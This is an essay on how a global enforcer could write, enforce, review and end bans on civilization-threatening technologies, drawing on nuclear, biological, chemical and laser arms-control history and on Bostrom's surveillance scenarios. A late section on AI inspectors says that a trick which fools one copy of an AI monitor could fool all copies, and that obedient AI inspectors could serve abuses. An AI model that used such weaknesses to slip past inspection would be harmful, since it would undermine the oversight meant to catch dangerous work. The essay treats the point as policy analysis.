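In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, governments agreed not to use poison gas or germs in war. The protocol left out nuclear weapons because scientists did not discover fission until 1938. A list of technologies to ban drawn up before an intelligence explosion could have similar gaps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for institutions that can handle challenges nobody has yet conceived of. Founders Pledge similarly recommends building up arms control in general, because people are bad at predicting which weapons will matter.

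If the ban lists specific technologies, everyone can know what is forbidden, and the enforcer has little room to expand its powers. But amending the list could take years, and new weapons might appear much faster than that during an intelligence explosion.

The alternative is a standing rule that lets the enforcer ban any technology that meets the test. This would be much faster, but the enforcer would decide the limits of its own power, often with poor evidence. Suppose one in every 1,000 worrying inventions is a black ball, and the enforcer recognizes 95% of black balls but wrongly condemns 5% of the rest. It would then ban about 50 harmless technologies for each dangerous one. That might be worth it to save civilization, but few people would keep trusting an enforcer with that record.

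Mistakes about which technologies to ban would do most of their harm by being permanent. The enforcer should therefore have a short list of named technologies, plus the power to suspend any other technology for a limited time, perhaps a year. The suspension would lapse unless people outside the enforcer agreed that the technology met the test for a ban. This would work for inventions that need a visible project or several stages of development, but it would not stop someone who discovered an easy weapon alone and used it at once.

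## Writing, enforcing and reviewing a ban

An enforcer that bans a dangerous technology must decide which acts break the ban, how inspectors will detect them, and when, if ever, the ban will end. Governments have tried different answers since at least 1925, and an enforcer could easily repeat their mistakes.

### Which act to forbid

A dangerous project usually goes through several stages, and a ban can start at any of them.

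| What the ban forbids | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Releasing a pathogen | Comes too late if one use is catastrophic |
| Possession | Keeping a private stock of bomb material | Small things are easy to hide |
| Production | Running an unlicensed enrichment plant | A legal plant may look the same |
| Precursors | Buying the building blocks of mirror bacteria | Honest buyers bear the cost |
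| Research | Making a virus more contagious | Science loses useful results |
| Information | Publishing a method | Copies spread, and others can rediscover it |

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, as Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory. A ban on use alone can restrain armies that fear retaliation, but it would not stop someone who wants to kill everybody and needs to succeed only once.

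A ban that starts at an earlier stage gives more warning but restricts more innocent people. A sensible compromise is the latest stage that still leaves inspectors time to act. Planners in 1946 thought about nuclear weapons this way. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) estimated that a government would need two or three years to turn the fuel from a "safe" power reactor into a few bombs. A government that seized a plant making bomb material might need only 12 months, according to the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Inspectors who take six months to notice and respond could act in time in both cases. But someone who already has a dangerous pathogen could release it the same day, so a ban on pathogens has to cover the work of making them.

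### Lines that inspectors can measure

A ban on "any technology that could devastate civilization" would match the enforcer's aim but be hard to apply. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post about proposed bans on artificial general intelligence, argues that such a definition is useless in law because nobody can apply it until the damage is done. That slightly overstates the problem, since a court could apply the definition in advance by relying on a forecast, but experts would then argue over the forecast in every case.

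The post recommends measurable limits, and gives nuclear examples: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It presents these as treaty limits, but strictly the first two are amounts that nuclear inspectors use to plan their work, and the third comes from an export-control arrangement. They still show the advantage of a numerical limit, which is that an inspector can check it by measurement.

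A numerical limit also lets people know exactly how much they can get away with. The post compares this to companies legally avoiding most of the tax a law was meant to collect. If the limit were 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per site, an owner with 20 sites could keep 24 kilograms at each and have 480 kilograms in all. A limit should therefore apply to everything an owner controls, and the enforcer should be able to lower it quickly if someone learns to do more with a smaller amount.

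The easiest rule to enforce bans an activity whatever its purpose, because inspectors do not have to judge intent. If only an international agency may mine uranium, then anyone else who mines it has broken the rule, which is a "red light" even if they say the uranium is for a power station (Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). The proposed ban on complete mirror genomes has the same advantage, but in most of biology inspectors would have to judge intent, because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons.

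In the post, the lawyer also proposes making people liable whether or not they meant harm. An enforcer would do better to separate stopping an activity from punishing it. Inspectors should be able to close a forbidden laboratory at once without proving intent, but a scientist who misread the rules should not get the same sentence as a would-be mass murderer.

### Explaining a ban without spreading the danger

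Explaining a ban can spread the dangerous idea, so anyone who drafts one may face the same dilemma as Leo Szilard in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

Secrets also become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten people and 95% with 300. Bostrom points out that some would publish because they sincerely believed openness was safer, so the person most confident of this would decide for everyone.

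The record of scientific secrecy is poor. Szilard persuaded some colleagues not to publish their work on fission, but others refused. In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published secrets of the hydrogen bomb even though the government had gone to court to stop it. Scientists' debate over whether to withhold certain results on bird flu drew more attention to them. Bostrom adds that this record may be misleading, because a successful cover-up would leave no public trace. He still regards censorship as a stopgap at best, since someone else can make the same discovery.

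Secrecy also has a political drawback. Howard Morland, who wrote the article in *The Progressive*, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. His argument would apply even more strongly to a worldwide enforcer. People cannot obey a rule that is kept secret or challenge one whose purpose they don't know.

When the danger is already public, as with nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria, the enforcer should explain it. In the rare case where an explanation would help an attacker, it could publish a rule somewhat broader than the danger and withhold the technical reasons. It might, for example, ban a whole class of experiments so that nobody could tell which one was dangerous. This would stop some harmless research, and reviewers from several countries would have to read the full reasons to make sure the enforcer had not invented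 them. This approach would not help with a weapon as simple as easy nukes, because a sudden worldwide ban on glass and batteries would lead physicists to try to guess the reason.

### The 1946 plans for atomic energy

The closest precedent for an enforcer is the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for global control of atomic energy that governments never carried out. Five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it for the US State Department in early 1946.

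Barnard and colleagues began by trying to design a system of inspection and unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Producing fuel for power stations and material for bombs involves mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what lawful work was for. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Able scientists would not want such a dreary job, and the staff would resent foreigners prying into their work.

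The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would itself own the uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do the research on explosives. Countries could still do safer work under licence. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would gain much by seizing those on its own territory.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's best argument for giving the Authority its own research was that an agency with only police duties would soon be out of date, because nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The report warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and this soon proved correct. According to the report, nobody was likely to reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Uranium also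 turned out to be much more common than people had thought, which, according to Summerscales, had made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s.

An enforcer needs scientists, or AI systems, who understand the banned technologies at least as well as anyone trying to build them. But losing control of an agency that studies every terrible weapon would be dangerous. The agency could reduce that danger by concentrating on how to detect forbidden work, and by letting several countries watch the few sites where it has to handle the banned technologies themselves.

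Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and deliberately interfering with its work. No country would be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working.

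The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks (Smith's 1946 telegram to Washington). Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But Baruch's proposal then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later.

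*International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations, finds that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. But the vote of ten to none shows that such support may achieve little if the one country that matters abstains. Baruch's failure suggests that a ban has to specify who gives up what, and when, so that nobody is defenceless at any step. An enforcer could credibly guarantee this once it existed, but governments would still have to agree on the order of steps while they were building it.

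### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, which covers far more than the Geneva Protocol did. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, is one of five countries with a veto.

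The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up an organization called Biopreparat, which worked on weapons under the cover of a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and left convinced that the work was for weapons, although their hosts denied it. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

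Inspectors could have asked why a vaccine factory needed such large fermenters, or gone to Sverdlovsk while the evidence was fresh. They might still have missed some things, since much of the work looked like ordinary medical research. But without a right of entry, other governments could only suspect violations. A ban needs a right to inspect from the day it takes effect, because members find it very hard to add one later.

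Countries have been trying for decades to agree on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement after six years of talks, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. A new working group began in 2023. It ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and made only modest progress in February 2026 (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026). By then the group had spent about 50 working days on substantive matters, and CBW Events (2026) counted ten more days before it has to report to a review conference in 2027. The last five are scheduled to begin on 7 December 2026 (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*).

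Success would mostly mean that talks could continue. Under the plan that CBW Events (2025) describes, another group would study compliance and verification and report its results to a conference in 2032, five years after the 2027 conference and 60 years after governments agreed the treaty.

### Chemical weapons and blinding lasers

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and an unusually good definition of a chemical weapon. Under its "general purpose criterion", any toxic chemical, including a newly invented one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and has it in a type and quantity that fits that purpose.

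It is hard to check compliance with a definition that depends on purpose, so the treaty also lists particular chemicals that members must declare and inspectors can check. The definition still covers chemicals that are not listed. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, no Novichok was on the lists, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Members added the Novichoks the following year. Drafters should likewise combine a broad prohibition, which covers inventions nobody has thought of yet, with a list that officials can update without rewriting the treaty.

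The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The rule is clever, but governments have been afraid to use it. None requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, even when they suspected cheating. An enforcer would do better to make such visits routine, so that they did not amount to public accusations.

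Blinding lasers are a rare case of a weapon that governments banned before armies had used it widely. In 1995 they agreed not to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies lost almost nothing by agreeing. One such weapon was already on sale, but no army had come to depend on them, and the ban still allowed the lasers that soldiers use to measure distance, even though these can blind someone by accident.

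The ban has held fairly well without inspectors, which suggests that the best time to forbid a weapon is before anyone's career, factory or defence plan relies on it. It is weak evidence for any stronger conclusion, because armies had other ways to disable soldiers and a violation would not have given anyone a decisive advantage. The makers of a doomsday weapon would have far more reason to cheat.

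### Watching everyone

If an enforcer can find no scarce material or machine to watch, it has to watch people. Bostrom describes a scenario like this, the "High-tech Panopticon", and deliberately gives its parts sinister names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that constantly send an encrypted recording to a computer. AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If the activity looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the recording and can ask for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers.

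Cost is not the main obstacle. At Bostrom's figure of about $140 per person a year, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. Staffing also looks possible. If the software referred each person to an officer once a year on average, and each case took ten minutes, the system would need about 670,000 full-time officers.

Bostrom suggests that the system might save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police and prisons. But this would require the authorities to use the tags against ordinary crime. An enforcer with a short list of prohibited acts should not do that, so it could not count on the savings, and it would be constantly tempted to widen its mandate to get them.

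False alarms are a much bigger problem. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and that a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. That is ten times the ratio Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept for jailing innocent people after a few cities had been destroyed.

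The table compares this detector with better ones, and with the same detector used only on buyers of a scarce material the weapon requires. The number of buyers and the number of plotters among them are invented.

| People watched | Innocent people flagged | Plotters among them | Innocent people accused | Share of the accused who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 million | 0.1% |
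| All 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | 800,000 | 1% |
| All 8 billion | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 8,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 buyers | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The detector at the chokepoint does as well as a universal detector that is a thousand times more accurate. Even at $10,000 each, watching 100,000 buyers would cost $1 billion a year, about a thousandth of the price of the Panopticon.

If a universal detector made new, independent mistakes every year, about 5% of people would be falsely accused at least once within 50 years. Officials could make it more cautious, but then it would miss more plotters. If it missed 10% of them, 800 would go free, and one might be enough to spread a contagious pathogen.

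An enforcer could respond to an accusation with measures milder than prison. Bostrom mentions stopping suspects from buying dangerous equipment, or making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. Someone wrongly barred from ordering synthetic DNA loses much less than someone wrongly jailed, so an enforcer could tolerate many more such mistakes, provided people could appeal quickly.

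The argument for universal surveillance is that chokepoints protect only against weapons somebody has foreseen. If a blogger worked out how to turn a new scientific result into an easy weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would mean "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future ruler would only have to turn it on. But he replies that a system built carefully in calm times might be safer than one built crudely in a panic.

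That reply is reasonable if a panic is likely. But every ruler for centuries would inherit the switched-off system, and any of them could misuse it. The technologies that most deserve a ban today have chokepoints for now, so an enforcer should start with those. It would have to accept that it might fail to stop an unexpected weapon that was easy to make.

### What AI inspectors would change

AI could address several of the objections that Barnard and colleagues raised in 1946. Human inspectors were scarce, expensive and likely to get bored, but an enforcer could run thousands of copies of an AI inspector to read every invoice and meter. AI could also reduce the fear of spying. An AI inspector could examine a factory's records on site, report only whether the factory had broken the rule, and then erase what it had read, so it would not carry trade secrets to a competitor.

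Bostrom describes a similar idea called "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before the surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the facts needed for a decision. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it in practice.

Governments have begun to discuss using AI to inspect for biological weapons. In December 2025 the United States held a meeting about its president's proposal to use AI in verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, though many aspects were still unresolved (CBW Events, 2025). AI might detect that a supposed vaccine company was buying supplies or hiring staff unsuited to making vaccines. It could not show what was inside an undeclared building, so inspectors would still need a right of entry.

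Copies of one AI also tend to make the same mistakes. If 30 human inspectors each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a fraud, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. Thirty copies of the same AI might all miss it, and a cheat who found a trick that worked on one copy could use it on all of them. An enforcer should use AI inspectors from several developers and keep some human inspectors who choose which sites they visit.

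The worst abuse would come from the people in charge. An inspector that can read every message to find a weapon can also find every member of an opposition party. Human police sometimes leak, refuse orders or defect, which is how the world learned the scale of the Soviet programme. Obedient AI inspectors would do none of this unless someone designed them to. The charter should therefore list the only questions the inspectors may answer, forbid the enforcer from passing on evidence of other crimes, and require the inspectors to report the enforcer's violations to outside bodies. National courts should be able to examine a record of every search.

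### How long a ban should last

The main reason to review bans is that better defences may make them unnecessary. A ban that is no longer necessary should end, because people would otherwise keep losing the technology's benefits for nothing.

Bans should be durable mainly because small risks add up. If a ban has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 10% chance of failing within a century and a 63% chance within a thousand years. Keeping the thousand-year risk below 1% would require a yearly chance of failure of about one in 100,000, a level of reliability that no human institution has come close to demonstrating.

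Reviewing a ban can itself cause the ban to fail. If officials reconsider a ban every ten years and have a 1% chance of wrongly lifting it each time, the chance that they do so within a thousand years is again 63%. The mistake may also be hard to undo, because people will have learned the methods and bought the machines by the time anyone wants to restore the ban.

But the same arithmetic applies to the enforcer. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a tyrant captures it, a thousand years of enforcement brings a 63% chance of tyranny. Over 50 years, the chance is only 5%. This is a strong argument for investing in defences against the banned technology, which could shorten the time the ban is needed.

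Drafters can choose among three arrangements. The first is a permanent ban, which has no end date, though people can still repeal it. It suits technologies with little legitimate use, because people would lose very little if the ban proved unnecessary.

A sunset clause ends a ban on a fixed date unless people renew it. It works well for limiting emergency powers, such as a one-year suspension of a newly discovered technology, but badly for controlling something that could kill a billion people, because opponents can end the ban just by delaying its renewal. New START, for example, expired with nothing to replace it. Even if members had a 95% chance of renewing a ban every ten years, it would have a 40% chance of lapsing within a century. The talks on biological weapons suggest that 95% is optimistic when every government has to agree.

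The third arrangement ends a ban when defences pass a stated test. It is the best choice for technologies that are dangerous and useful, such as research on contagious pathogens. The test there could be whether measles outbreaks die out on their own. The test should be as measurable as the ban. Neither the enforcer, which may want to keep its powers, nor the companies that hope to sell the technology should decide whether the defences have passed, and independent teams should try to defeat the defences before that decision is made. The enforcer could then lift the ban in stages and restore it if the defences weakened, but only where an early mistake could be reversed, which might not be the case with mirror bacteria.

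### Keeping a mistake from becoming permanent

A ban on studying a technology can prevent researchers from finding evidence that the ban is unnecessary, for example because the technology is safer than people feared or easy to defend against. An enforcer should therefore license research on the risks of each banned technology and publish any findings that would not help an attacker. This research should be indirect where possible and otherwise take place at inspected sites.

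Deciding when to hold reviews would be especially difficult during an intelligence explosion. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet to review it about every five years. If technology advanced ten times as fast, each interval would contain 50 years of ordinary progress, but people would not think ten times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the problem to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. It also quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who believed the American government would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

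Temporary measures need frequent reviews during the upheaval, perhaps every few months, but permanent decisions should wait where they safely can. Any permanent ban adopted in a hurry should have one compulsory review, from scratch, after things have calmed down. The ban should stay in force during that review so that a deadlock does not end it by accident.

Requiring a large majority in two votes several years apart would be a better rule for lifting a ban than requiring unanimity or a bare majority. Unanimity would let a single government keep a mistaken ban in place forever, while under a bare majority, a brief lapse in judgment could end a ban that had kept everyone safe for centuries. If each vote had a 10% chance of wrongly favoring repeal, and the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly lifting a ban would be 1%. The real chance would be higher, because public moods can last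 for years and the same one could sway both votes.

The people voting in 300 years will also need to know why the ban exists in order to judge it fairly. By then nobody will remember a world in which the technology was a threat, and a ban that has worked perfectly will look pointless. The people who write the ban should leave a full account of the evidence, including what would have changed their minds. If some of the reasons are too dangerous to publish, several countries should keep sealed copies.
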